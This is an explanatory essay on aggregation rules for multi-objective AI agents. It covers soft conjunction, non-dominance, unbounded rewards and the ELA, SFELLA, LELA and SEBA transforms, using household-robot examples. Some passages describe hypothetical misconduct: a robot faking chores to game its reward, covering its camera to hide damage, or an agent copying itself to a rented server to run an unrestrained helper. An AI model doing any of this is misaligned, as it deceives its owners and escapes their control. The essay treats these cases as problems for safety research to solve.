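# Balancing several objectives in an AI agent: soft conjunction and non-dominance as requirements on the aggregation rule

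## What do the two requirements ask of an agent with several objectives?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it. In multi-objective decision-making, the agent has several objectives, which are things it should achieve or protect, each measured by its own number. The agent still has to choose one action, so its designers need an aggregation rule, a function that combines the values of all objectives into one score or one ranking of actions. Some researchers in AI safety want this rule to meet two requirements. Soft conjunction requires the rule to serve all objectives together, so that a surplus on one only partly makes up for a shortfall on another. Non-dominance requires that no single objective decide the choice regardless of the others, however large its reward can grow.

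Both requirements grew out of reinforcement learning, a way of training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state (an estimate called a Q-value), and it comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates. In the textbook form the reward is a single number, and designers with several objectives combine them into that number by hand. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a water reservoir, where designers might set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power generated and a small penalty whenever irrigation falls short. They then run the agent and change the numbers if they dislike what it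 does. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the designers see only the behaviour that their own guesses produce. It also leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that, in this case, a government should decide.

### Vectors, sums and transforms

The multi-objective alternative makes the reward a vector, a list with one entry per objective, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each entry. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert (2021) use "make money" and "avoid negative impacts on my environment" as example objectives. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, reports the argument that separate entries may produce behaviour in line with human wishes where a single number makes this difficult or impossible.

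Take a household robot. It earns one point for each chore it finishes and loses points for damage to the house. It has four plans for the afternoon:

| Plan | Chores | Damage | Plain sum | Sum with square root of chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Hurried | 9 | −4 | 5 | −1 |
| Clumsy | 4 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest aggregation rule is the weighted sum, also called linear aggregation. It multiplies each objective's value by a fixed weight and adds the results: S = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ. With both weights at 1, the hurried plan beats the careful one by 5 to 4. If the owner doubles the weight on damage, the careful plan wins by 4 to 1. The weights set an exchange rate between chores and damage, and that rate stays the same however many chores the robot has done and however much it has broken.

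A transform is a function that the rule applies to each objective's value before adding, so that S = f₁(V₁) + f₂(V₂) + … + fₙ(Vₙ). The transforms that matter here are concave, which means that their slope never rises: each further unit adds no more than the one before. The square root is concave. It turns the first chore into a gain of 1, the second into a gain of about 0.41 and the ninth into about 0.17. With the square root on chores and damage left as it is, the careful plan wins by 2 to −1. For losses, concavity has the opposite effect, since each further unit of loss costs at least as much as the last. A concave transform on damage could make the fourth broken plate count for more than the first. (A straight line also satisfies the definition, so concavity by itself does not rule out the weighted sum. The transform has to bend.)

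Some comparisons need no exchange rate between objectives. An option is Pareto-dominated when another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The careful plan Pareto-dominates the clumsy plan because it completes as many chores and causes less damage. It also Pareto-dominates the idle plan. Neither the careful plan nor the hurried plan dominates the other, because each is better on one objective. The options that no other option Pareto-dominates make up the Pareto front, which Ropke's (2026) dissertation describes as a classical solution set that captures efficient trade-offs for certain decision-makers. The front narrows the robot's choices for the afternoon to the careful and hurried plans but doesn't rank them.

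Non-dominance is easily confused with Pareto dominance, which is a relation between options. Non-dominance limits the power of an objective within an aggregation rule. A rule can avoid every Pareto-dominated option and still violate non-dominance. Suppose the robot ranks plans by chores alone and considers damage only to break ties. It will never pick a Pareto-dominated plan, but it will burn the house down to get one extra chore done, because the chores objective dominates.

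### The requirements, applied to the robot

The robot's owner wants the chores done and the house undamaged. The idle plan damages nothing but is useless, while the hurried plan gets a lot done and leaves the owner with a repair bill. "Conjunction" is the logician's term for "and", and soft conjunction requires the rule to join the owner's two wishes in this way. It is soft because it still allows some trade-offs, so a scratched table leg may be acceptable in exchange for an afternoon's work. Under a hard "and", any damage at all would count as failure, and the robot would probably do no chores.

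That worry grows with the number of objectives. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) considers a system that has dozens of competing objectives and can choose to do nothing. Nearly every action will score negatively on some objective, so a strict rule would select doing nothing most of the time.

Non-dominance requires that no number of finished chores can justify wrecking the house. Under the plain sum, a plan with four points of damage overtakes the careful plan once it offers more than 8 chores. Under the square root, it needs more than 36. The square root therefore makes the damage much harder to justify, but enough chores can still outweigh it. Whether that satisfies the requirement depends on how strictly one reads it. On a lenient reading, it is enough that each further chore counts for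 less than the one before. On a strict reading, there must be a limit to what chores can add in total, which the square root does not provide.

A rule can meet either requirement and fail the other. If the robot counts chores one for one up to ten and ignores the rest, chores can offset at most ten points of damage, so they cannot dominate. Below ten, however, they still offset damage at the full rate, so the hurried plan still wins by 5 to 4 and soft conjunction fails. The square root meets soft conjunction, because each chore after the first offsets less damage than the one before, but it fails non-dominance, because enough chores can still offset any amount of damage.

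### Where the requirements come from

"Soft conjunction" is a label, not an established term, for an idea that has several names. The earliest one covered here comes from the 2021 workshop paper, in which Smith and colleagues wrote down three design principles to guide their search for an aggregation rule for agents that have to respect conflicting human values.

One principle, "loss aversion, conservatism, or soft maximin", is to raise the lowest value in the set "while also not entirely disregarding optimization of other values". Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst-served objective is best served, and the softened version is effectively soft conjunction. Another principle, "balancing outcomes across objectives", overlaps with it. If each objective stands for a moral system that might be the correct one, the agent should avoid a strongly negative outcome on any of them.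 If each stands for a person's preferences, balance amounts to fairness between people. The remaining principle, zero-point consistency, requires the rule to preserve the sign of an objective's value, so that the agent can compare an action with doing nothing. This principle is not part of either requirement.

When the three extended the work for a journal in 2023, they added requirements to the list, including that the agent should stay sensitive to gains, since an agent that only avoids losses has no practical use. This requirement is in tension with non-dominance, because a designer who flattens the value of chores to stop them from dominating also gives the robot less reason to do them.

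None of the 2021 principles explicitly requires non-dominance. Balancing comes closest, because a rule that avoids terrible outcomes on every objective will not accept a fire in exchange for finished chores. Smith and colleagues are more direct in the forum post, where they list as an unsolved problem how to put competing values on suitable scales "to ensure one does not dominate over the others". They treat dominance as a problem of units, while Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, traces it to rewards without an upper limit. He writes that some objectives could bring infinite reward, and that such rewards "should not dominate safety objectives or even exclude balancing of other performance objectives". Non-dominance therefore protects performance objectives as well as safety, so it also forbids the robot to let the laundry pile up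 forever because dusting brings more reward.

The same post has the fullest statement of soft conjunction, under the heading "Multiple Conjunctive Objectives". Living things need food, water, rest and company, and eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. Pihlakas argues that an agent with goals of this kind "cannot ignore most while excessively optimising just one". He mainly means homeostatic objectives, which have a target value, so that both too little and too much count as losses. Taken literally, his demand is a hard conjunction, since every need must reach at least a sufficient level. The scoring he proposes is softer because it adds up weighted squared distances from the targets, so a small shortfall on one need can still be outweighed by an improvement on another.

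He extends the idea to objectives without a target and calls this "balancing across objectives", which he explains as "considering the utilities of multiple objectives roughly equally". For unbounded objectives, the utilities are the values after a transform with diminishing returns, so equal attention to dusting and laundry need not mean as many dusted shelves as folded shirts.

All these formulations of non-dominance concern gains. They don't limit how much a loss may count, and concave transforms tend to make large losses count for more. Pihlakas warns that an objective the agent cannot meet without sacrificing everything else would become a "negative utility monster", adapting the philosophers' term for a being whose enormous gains would entitle it to everyone's resources. Such an objective would always be the furthest from satisfied, so the agent would spend all its effort on it. His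 answer is triage, in which the agent gives up some objectives. This is hard to reconcile with a demand to serve all of them together, and he lists it among the open problems.

The case for the two requirements so far rests on analogy and on judgement about what people value. Organisms keep many needs in balance, people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and nobody knows which moral theory is right. These are sensible grounds for a design choice, but they don't settle how much balance an agent should have or how much work it should give up for that balance.

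### The objection that it is still one objective

A commenter on the 2021 forum post objected to the terminology used throughout the subject. The commenter asked whether an agent that computes a vector of values V, then applies a rule S to get a score, is doing ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning with S(V) as the objective.

Mathematically, any fixed rule S that outputs a score does reduce several objectives to a single one, S(V). Only rules that compare vectors directly, such as by a strict order of priority, appear to avoid this. The two requirements still apply because they are conditions on S, and calling S(V) a single objective doesn't determine whether a thousand chores can make up for a fire.

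Treating S(V) as just another reward also creates a technical problem. Standard methods assume that rewards add up from step to step, and Hayes and colleagues point out that a non-linear score breaks this assumption. Four chores worth 1 each score 2 if the robot takes the square root of the total, but 4 if it takes the square root of each chore and adds the results. A designer who gives the second quantity to an ordinary learning algorithm has therefore changed the problem it solves.

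The reader who raised the objection also offered two reasons to keep the vector. One is that people can inspect it. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has smashed a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a single value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. An agent with a vector can report that swerving would have cut the chance of hitting the vase to almost zero but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or whether the estimate was sound and the rule gave a harmless bump too much weight.

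The other reason is control while the agent runs. In the reader's model of the brain, a plan that involves eating gains points when a person is hungry and loses them when the person feels sick, so the combining rule changes with the state of the body. Similarly, the robot's owner could raise the weight on damage for an afternoon when guests bring a toddler.

Both advantages depend on when the agent combines its objectives. If the designers combine everything into one reward before training, nobody can inspect the separate entries later. Smith and colleagues apply their transforms to the Q-values, so the entries stay separate until the robot picks an action. But Q-values learned under one rule predict what happens if the robot keeps acting by that rule, so they can be inaccurate once the owner replaces it. Hayes and colleagues therefore envisage agents that learn in advance how to act under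 a range of trade-offs and switch between the results. A robot without that preparation would need time to relearn after the rule changed.

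## Why stop one objective from dominating when rewards have no upper limit?

An owner who adjusts the weights whenever guests arrive can raise the work reward needed to outweigh damage, but if that reward has no upper limit, no choice of positive weights rules damage out. Suppose a very cautious owner puts a weight of 0.99 on avoiding damage and 0.01 on work. A plan that causes d units of damage and earns a work reward of W scores 0.01W − 0.99d, so the robot prefers it to doing nothing whenever W is greater than 99d. If breaking a plate counts as one unit of damage, a work reward above 99 is enough to outweigh it. If burning down the house counts as 1,000 units, a reward above 99,000 is enough.

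### Every loss has a price

A more cautious owner could move the weights to 0.999 on avoiding damage and 0.001 on work. The robot would then break a plate for anything over 999 units of work and burn the house down for anything over 999,000. In general, the robot will cause a loss if the work gained exceeds the size of the loss multiplied by the ratio of the first weight to the second. This threshold is finite whenever both weights are above zero. Only a weight of zero on work would rule out such trades, but then the robot would have no reason to do any chores.

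A reward large enough to outweigh a fire is harmless if the robot can never earn it. If work could never bring in more than 5,000 units, the 0.99 weighting would rule out the fire, although it would still let the robot smash fifty plates for a big enough job. An owner who knew that limit could work out safe weights in advance. Without a limit this is impossible, because some possible reward would outweigh any given amount of damage. The house is then protected only by the robot's lack of opportunity to earn that much, and this protection weakens as the robot becomes more capable and finds more ways to earn reward.

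In an experiment from *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), a large enough task reward seems to have outweighed the penalty for a side effect. In one task, an agent must push a box out of the way to reach a goal. The quick push leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slower one keeps it movable. The researchers multiplied the reward for the main task by factors from 0.01 to 100 and scored the agents on a separate measure that counts side effects heavily. With the factor at 0.01, an agent that simply added its objectives averaged 10.82 during training. At 0.1 its average was −14.95, and it stayed within 0.03 of that value at 1, 10 and 100. The task reward had probably outweighed the penalty for the bad push by 0.1, so a further thousandfold increase made no difference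 because the agent was already making that push.

Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect on a weighted sum as multiplying its weight by ten. But as Smith and colleagues note, the larger reward could also reflect a different environment. Weights that were safe in one house may be unsafe in another where work earns more reward.

Another problem with the weighted sum is that in some environments no set of weights leads the agent to the best compromise, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out. Suppose the robot can stay idle, do 10 chores with 10 units of damage, or do 4 chores with 5 units of damage, and the weights on chores and damage add up to 1. The robot stays idle if the weight on chores is below half, and does 10 chores if it is above half. It never chooses the middle plan, so an owner who slowly raises the weight on chores will see the robot jump from doing nothing to doing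 all 10 chores. In their work on side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that for some problems, tuning a single-reward agent to behave safely took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one.

In *Reward is Enough*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new ones, or build a corporation. Silver and his co-authors present this as an attraction of the approach, but it reminded Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Their reply, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, calls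 unrestricted maximisation of a single reward "inherently dangerous" and recommends separate objectives for matters such as safety and ethics. But if the designer puts those objectives into a weighted sum and the pebble reward has no upper limit, the agent will still break a law for enough pebbles.

### What "no upper limit" can mean

Each pebble adds at most 1 to the reward, so the total has no upper limit only because the agent can keep collecting pebbles. This is different from a reward that can be enormous all at once. In this debate, "infinite" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

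Money is the clearest example of a reward with no upper limit even in a single step, since one deal can bring in any amount. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* gives money as an example, along with building up guarantees against future risks. An agent with such an objective could gain enough reward from one action to outweigh the penalty for a disaster.

Small rewards can also add up over time. Reinforcement-learning agents usually discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever then totals 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Without discounting, the total grows without limit. With the owner's weights of 0.99 on damage and 0.01 on work, one unit of damage counts as much as 99 units of work. If the robot must break one antique (one unit of damage)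 to start earning 1 unit of work per step, it will do so at γ = 0.99, because the work totals 100. At γ = 0.999 the work totals 1,000, enough to outweigh ten units of damage, and without discounting it outweighs any finite amount.

The outcome depends largely on how the designer penalizes damage. If the broken antique also incurs a one-unit penalty at every later step, the loss grows as fast as the gain, and the robot leaves the antique alone. Rewarding chores indefinitely but penalizing breakages only once favors the chores, even if the weights stay the same.

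Objectives with a natural point of satisfaction can accumulate in the same way. Pihlakas mentions the human need for novelty, which a person can satisfy today but which returns tomorrow. He calls such objectives "rate-limited", meaning they are bounded at any one time but unbounded across time.

In other cases rewards have an upper limit but the designer can't estimate it, which in practice causes the same problem as having no limit. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses a planner who cares about both the total and the average wellbeing of a population. The planner might find weights that look sensible for the world's present population. If a new technology then allows a much larger population, the total could grow so much that the average hardly affects the decision. The population is still finite, but the planner chose the weights for a much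 smaller one.

Eckersley also warns that rescaling an objective nonlinearly does not solve the problem if the rescaled value still has no upper limit. Any unbounded, increasing function of total wellbeing ranks a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. In the robot example, if the owner replaces W with ln(1 + W) and keeps the weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the work needed to outweigh one plate rises from 99 units to about 10⁴³. No household could supply that much work, but the amount is still finite, so the logarithm satisfies only the lenient reading of non-dominance.

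Arithmetic breaks down when a reward is literally infinite. One hundredth of infinity is still infinity, and so is infinity minus any finite amount of damage. A plan that earns infinite reward and burns down the house therefore ties with one that earns infinite reward and leaves the house standing. If another objective has an infinite loss, the sum is undefined. Undiscounted rewards have the same problem, since 1 per step and 2 per step both add up to infinity over an endless future, though anyone would prefer 2. Uncertainty makes this worse, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Pihlakas writes about "potential infinite rewards", but his examples suggest that he means rewards that grow without limit, so most of his argument does not depend on infinite values.

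### Would a bounded or clipped reward be enough?

An engineer could object that real agents never meet an unbounded reward, because computers store finite numbers, tasks end, and designers can clip rewards by replacing every value above some limit with the limit itself. On this view, the problem comes from taking the mathematics too literally.

But a limit prevents dominance only if it is low compared with everything else at stake. The largest number in a common computer format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, is a finite limit but far too high to protect the house. Even a modest limit can be too high. With the 0.99 weighting and a cap of 10,000 units on everything the robot earns from work, the robot would not burn down the house, because that would take 99,000 units of work reward to outweigh. It would still wreck a room at 100 units of damage, because 9,900 units outweigh that. To protect a single plate,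 the owner would have to set the cap at 99 or below. So a cap can work, as the objection says, provided that the designer chooses it together with the weights and knows which losses it has to prevent.

Clipping also discards information. A robot that counts only the first 10 chores has no reason to prefer an afternoon with 40, even when the extra work causes no damage. Clipping losses is more dangerous because, with a limit of one unit of damage per step, a broken plate counts the same as a house fire. A robot that is going to break a plate anyway gets no extra penalty for starting a fire in the same step. A limit on each step also doesn't cap the total, as the stream of single units showed.

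Unlike a clip, a smooth ceiling still rewards gains at high values, but the reward becomes very small. One function that Smith and colleagues tested, 1 − e⁻ˣ, turns an objective's value of 1 into 0.63, 5 into 0.993 and 10 into 0.99995, so doubling the value from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. They acknowledge that the function gives very little weight to increases beyond 1. The rule that did best in their tests uses a logarithm for gains, partly because a logarithm has no ceiling and so keeps more of the incentive to achieve things. Their preference for it shows that the lost incentive matters, because they were trying to stop objectives from dominating one another and, without a ceiling, a large enough gain in one objective can still outweigh any loss in another.

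### Does preventing dominance help against Goodhart's law?

So far the work reward has measured real work, but in practice a reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A strong optimiser tends to find cases where the two differ. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it. If the reward counts a chore every time a drawer closes, the robot can raise its reward by opening and closing the same drawer all afternoon. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point lowers performance on the true goal. The paper proposes stopping training early, at a point that provably avoids the decline.

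Smith and colleagues suggest that banning dominance would also help. When an agent puts all its effort into one measure, that measure replaces the aim it stood for. If the agent has several "somewhat uncorrelated" measures, and the aggregation rule lets none of them dominate, the agent has less reason to push any of them so far that it no longer reflects its aim. In their forum post, they describe each objective as a safety objective against the others. For example, an agent that pursued only human happiness might keep people in a "gilded cage", and an objective for human autonomy would count against that plan.

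Suppose that a robot can register 100,000 false chores by ripping out the kitchen drawers, which causes 1,000 units of damage. With weights of 0.99 on damage and 0.01 on chores, it gains 1,000 points and loses 990, so it rips out the drawers. If the owner caps the work objective at 50 chores, faking chores gains at most half a point, and the robot leaves the drawers alone. But if the robot can fake 50 chores without breaking anything, it will still do so and leave the dishes dirty. A ban on dominance limits what the agent will sacrifice for a false measurement, but it does not remove the incentive to produce one.

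Smith and colleagues offer the Goodhart argument as motivation but do not test it. They also concede that a larger set of objectives can combine in exponentially more ways, so the agent's behavior may be no easier to predict.

Some people argue the opposite, that extra objectives make Goodhart's law worse. Suppose each measure has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit without limit. A single measure is then probably fine, but with twenty measures the chance of at least one such flaw is 64%. One flaw is enough to dominate a weighted sum, because the agent can put all its effort into that objective and outweigh the other nineteen. Pihlakas replies that the worry applies "trivially only when these objectives are unbounded and are aggregated linearly". This reply is sound for a rule that caps each objective, since the agent can then get no more from the flawed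 measure than its cap allows.

Pihlakas himself describes a less trivial case. Measures at different scales, such as individuals and whole groups, can hide a large problem if the designer combines them badly. Under his squared-distance scoring, a group that falls 10 units short receives a penalty of 100 points, but the same shortfall recorded as ten people who are each 1 unit short receives a penalty of only 10. An agent under that rule could neglect the group for a small penalty, even though the rule has no unbounded or linear reward for gains.

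Correlated errors are a more general weakness. If the robot judges finished chores, tidiness and its owner's satisfaction through the same camera, it can raise all three measures together by pushing the mess under the bed. No objective dominates, but the room is still dirty. Adding a fourth measure from the same camera would not help. The argument by Smith and colleagues depends on measures that fail in different ways, so a designer would have to check how the measures fail as well as how many there are.

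A transform that magnifies losses gives the robot a stronger reason to prevent damage, but also a stronger reason to hide it, for example by throwing a sheet over the camera. In their forum post, Smith and colleagues list as a related open problem that an agent whose values conflict strongly might have an incentive to modify or eliminate some of them to get a higher total.

Balancing objectives does not directly protect anything that no objective measures. *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart* points out that the Goodhart problem always remains if the designer misses key variables. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system that optimises many variables, but whose objective depends on only some of them, will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose nobody gave the robot an objective for air quality. It could fill the house with solvent fumes to get the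 floor slightly cleaner, because the fumes would not lower its score. Diminishing returns on cleaning make the gain smaller, but any gain outweighs a penalty of zero. A target with an "enough" point helps more, because the robot has no reason to keep using solvent once the floor is clean enough, but it may still use solvent to reach that point.

Balance may not need a special rule. One cautious rule scores each action under several utility functions that might describe what people want, and judges it by its lowest score. The usual alternative, the Bayesian one, weights each function by its probability. *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart* argues that anyone who prefers the minimum should have a good reason to expect it to work, and that a designer with such a reason could include it in the Bayesian calculation, which can also weigh the advantage against other gains. *Using expected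 utility for Good(hart)* argues that an agent can behave conservatively while maximising expected utility if its utility function reflects everything its designers know, including their uncertainty about which variables people care about. A softened minimum would work as well as a strict one in that utility function.

This changes the reason for requiring non-dominance more than it changes how the agent behaves. If people really are badly off whenever one important thing is missing, an agent with the right utility function will refuse to sacrifice that thing for more of something else. A designer who is confident of that could derive non-dominance from what people value. A designer who is unsure might still want it as a safeguard, but would then need to explain why they chose this safeguard over another.

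### Strong helpers and strong rivals

An agent with moderate objectives could still cause extreme behaviour by building a less moderate agent. A commenter on Pihlakas's 2025 post describes an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant. It is too lazy to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server, copy its own code there and disable the laziness in the copy. The copy would then keep working to raise the probability that the bin holds the right number of paperclips, from 99.99% to 99.9999% and so on. In the commenter's view, giving the AI other objectives would not change this, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

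Limiting the reward does not by itself limit the agent's effort. In this example, the reward for making 100 paperclips is capped, but the agent can always do more to become surer that it has made them.

Pihlakas grants that this is plausible. He regards homeostasis as one of several necessary properties and does not claim that it is sufficient. He mainly disputes the commenter's assumption that using the helper has no downside for the main agent. If the fortress harms any of the main agent's other objectives, the agent has to account for that harm, possibly before it launches the helper. He adds that the main agent would be legally responsible for what the helper does, and that a properly built helper would itself recognise diminishing returns and eventually stop building walls. He also doubts that the task makes sense as described, since somebody presumably ordered the paperclips and will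 come to collect them.

The strongest of these points is that the last gains in an objective are worth too little to justify harm elsewhere. Going from 99.99% to 99.9999% adds only about one ten-thousandth of the objective's full value, so even a small expected harm should deter a balanced agent. But the agent has to foresee the harm, and one of its objectives has to measure it, so the problem of unmeasured harms remains. Legal liability deters the agent only if it cares about liability. The claim that a proper helper would be moderate describes what a good agent ought to build, but doesn't explain what would make the agent build it. Another commenter thought the design was a great fit for agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and don't make large numbers of copies of themselves, which seems a fair estimate of where the reply applies.

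Pihlakas has raised a further worry himself. If other developers keep building agents that maximise without limit, those agents might gain power and dominate the balanced ones, which do not try to acquire as much. Someone could also manipulate a balanced agent by deliberately pushing one of its variables far from its target, for instance by creating a danger that the agent then has to deal with. Against this he sets the hope that balanced agents will cooperate better, because they gain little from capturing every resource. Both the worry and the hope are conjectures about a contest that nobody has run at scale. (Tests on language models bear on a different question, whether today's systems keep their balance in the first place.)

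His 2025 post strengthens the worry by arguing that an agent would lose out if it spent everything it had on proving itself safe, because nobody would build it or give it resources. The same pressure could work against a trading agent that stops seeking money after its first few million, if its owner's competitors run agents that never stop.

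## How can "no objective may dominate" be written as a condition on the rule?

The strict reading of non-dominance puts a ceiling on how much an objective can add to the agent's score. For example, a trading agent would stop seeking money after its first few million. The lenient reading lets the agent keep seeking money, as long as it cares less about each new million than about the one before. Both readings can be stated exactly as conditions on the transform f that the rule applies to an objective's value x.

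### Fading and capped influence

Take a rule that adds transformed values, and suppose that every transform is increasing, so that more of an objective never lowers the score. An objective has fading influence if the slope of its transform, written f′(x), tends to 0 as x grows. It has capped influence if its transform has a finite upper limit, some number M that f(x) never exceeds. (Neither name is standard.)

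Fading influence restricts the exchange rate between chores and damage. After x chores, one more chore adds roughly f′(x) to the score, while one more unit of damage subtracts the same amount as before. The number of extra chores needed to justify one more unit of damage therefore rises without limit.

Capped influence limits the total amount an objective can contribute. If f(0) = 0, chores add at most M to the overall score, however many the robot does. They can therefore never justify damage that lowers the score by more than M, as the strict reading requires.

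For an increasing concave transform, a cap guarantees fading. The slope never rises and never drops below zero, so it must settle towards some value m. Suppose m were greater than zero. Each further unit would then add at least m, and k further units would add at least km, which passes any ceiling once k is large enough. So a transform with a ceiling must have m = 0. (The proof needs concavity. A staircase whose steps get lower and lower but stay equally steep can remain under a ceiling forever, and its slope never settles at 0.)

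The reverse is not true, because a function's slope can shrink toward zero without the function having a ceiling. The slope of ln(1 + x) is 1/(1 + x), which falls to 0.01 after 99 chores, but the function still grows without limit. It reaches 10 at about 22,000 chores and 20 at about 485 million.

The simplest capped transform rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the one for the household robot, which counts ten chores and ignores the rest. Malerba and Mannion (2021), in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, trained agents on such functions, which they call dual threshold utilities. Their agent moves around a grid and collects red, green and yellow items. If red items have a weight of 10 and a threshold of 2, the agent gets 10 for each of the first two red items and nothing for the third. The cap also gives the agent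 a stopping point, because an episode ends once no remaining item is worth taking.

Malerba and Mannion set the thresholds for wasted time and for bumping into walls at 31. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, so these penalties are never clipped, and every wasted step and collision counts.

### Which transforms meet which condition?

*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes concave functions as a widely used way to combine objectives. But linear functions are also concave, so one has to check each formula against the two conditions.

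Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose four rules: exponential loss aversion (ELA), split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) and squared error based alignment (SEBA). They compare these with an older rule, MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials). All five add up the transformed values.

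| Transform | Formula | Upper limit | Slope for large x | Influence of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −e⁻ˣ | 0 | tends to 0 | capped |
| ELA | 1 − e⁻ˣ | 1 | tends to 0 | capped |
| SFELLA | ln(1 + x) if x > 0; otherwise 1 − e⁻ˣ | none | tends to 0 | fading, not capped |
| LELA | 1 + x − e⁻ˣ | none | tends to 1 | neither |
| SEBA, performance objectives | x | none | always 1 | neither |
| SEBA, alignment objectives | −x², for x ≤ 0 only | 0 | x cannot exceed 0 | capped |

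MORE and ELA differ only by the constant 1, which shifts every action's score equally, so the two rules lead to the same choices. The constant gives ELA zero-point consistency, so an action with a positive total beats one that leaves every objective at zero.

SFELLA keeps ELA's formula for losses but uses a logarithm for gains. The two pieces meet at zero with the same slope, 1, so the curve has no kink. Smith and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep more of the incentive for gains. With it, an objective's influence fades as its gains grow, but its contribution has no cap.

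LELA is ELA plus x. Its slope is 1 + e⁻ˣ, which equals 2 at zero and falls towards 1 but never below it. However many chores the robot has done, the next one adds at least a full point. A concave function may therefore do little to limit large gains. LELA is concave and gives losses more weight than gains, but it still behaves like a weighted sum when the number of chores is large enough.

SEBA adds performance objectives, such as chores, one for one, and subtracts the square of the violation for alignment objectives. The alignment term can't rise above zero, its value when there is no violation, so it needs no cap, but nothing limits the performance term, and enough chores can outweigh any amount of damage. However, the designer doesn't have to decide what counts as zero performance, because each extra chore adds the same amount wherever the count starts.

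### How much gain makes up for a loss?

The classification describes how the rule behaves in the limit, but a designer also needs to know how it behaves at ordinary values. Suppose two objectives are both at zero and an action would lower one of them. The table shows how much the other would have to rise to bring the total back to zero. For SEBA, the loss is on an alignment objective and the gain on a performance objective.

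| Rule | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SEBA | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| LELA | 0.66 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21 |
| SFELLA | 0.91 | 4.6 | 594 | 194 million |
| ELA and MORE | 1.05 | no gain suffices | no gain suffices | no gain suffices |

Under ELA, a loss of L subtracts eᴸ − 1 points, while the largest possible gain adds just under 1. Losses therefore become impossible to offset once eᴸ reaches 2, which happens at L = ln 2, or about 0.69. Smaller losses can still be offset, so the cap doesn't ban all damage. For example, the robot can make up for half a unit of damage with about one chore.

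SFELLA never reaches that point, but the gain needed to offset a loss grows extremely fast. To offset a loss of L, the robot needs a gain of exp(eᴸ − 1) − 1, which is about 1.9 × 10²³ for a loss of 4. This growth comes from combining a logarithm for gains with an exponential for losses. If either one is replaced with a one-for-one scale, a loss of 3 needs a gain of only about 19. With both, it needs a gain of about 194 million, because the exponential turns the loss into about 19 points and the logarithm makes each of those points harder to earn than the last.

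The same formula can also be solved for the largest loss that a given gain would justify. Under SFELLA, a gain of a million justifies a loss of about 2.7, and a gain of a billion justifies a loss of about 3.1. The corresponding losses are 13.8 and 20.7 under LELA, and a million and a billion under the weighted sum. Under ELA, no gain justifies a loss of 0.7 or more.

SFELLA's failure on the strict condition is more or less a technicality for losses of several units, because an agent would need to multiply an already absurdly large reward by a thousand to offset another 0.4 units of damage. But SFELLA gives hardly any protection against small losses. It lets the robot do half a unit of damage for less than one chore. What counts as small depends on the designer's choice of units. If the designer measures damage in units ten times larger, the loss of 3 becomes a loss of 0.3, and a gain of about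 0.42, rather than 194 million, offsets it.

SEBA is weakest against violations below one unit, because squaring shrinks them. Half a unit of damage lowers the score by a quarter of a point, less than under the plain sum, and a tenth of a unit lowers it by a hundredth. SEBA penalizes damage more than the plain sum does only above one unit.

A designer can also make some objectives matter more than others while keeping the cap. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, wanted an agent that explores out of curiosity but looks after itself first. Their example is a drone that runs out of battery while searching for new charging stations. Their rule, C-MORE, subtracts a constant c from an objective's value before applying the exponential, so the contribution becomes −exp(−(V − c)). In their experiments, they set c to 5 for self-preservation objectives and 0 for curiosity. The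 agent must then build up a value of 5 on self-preservation before the two kinds of objective carry equal weight at the margin.

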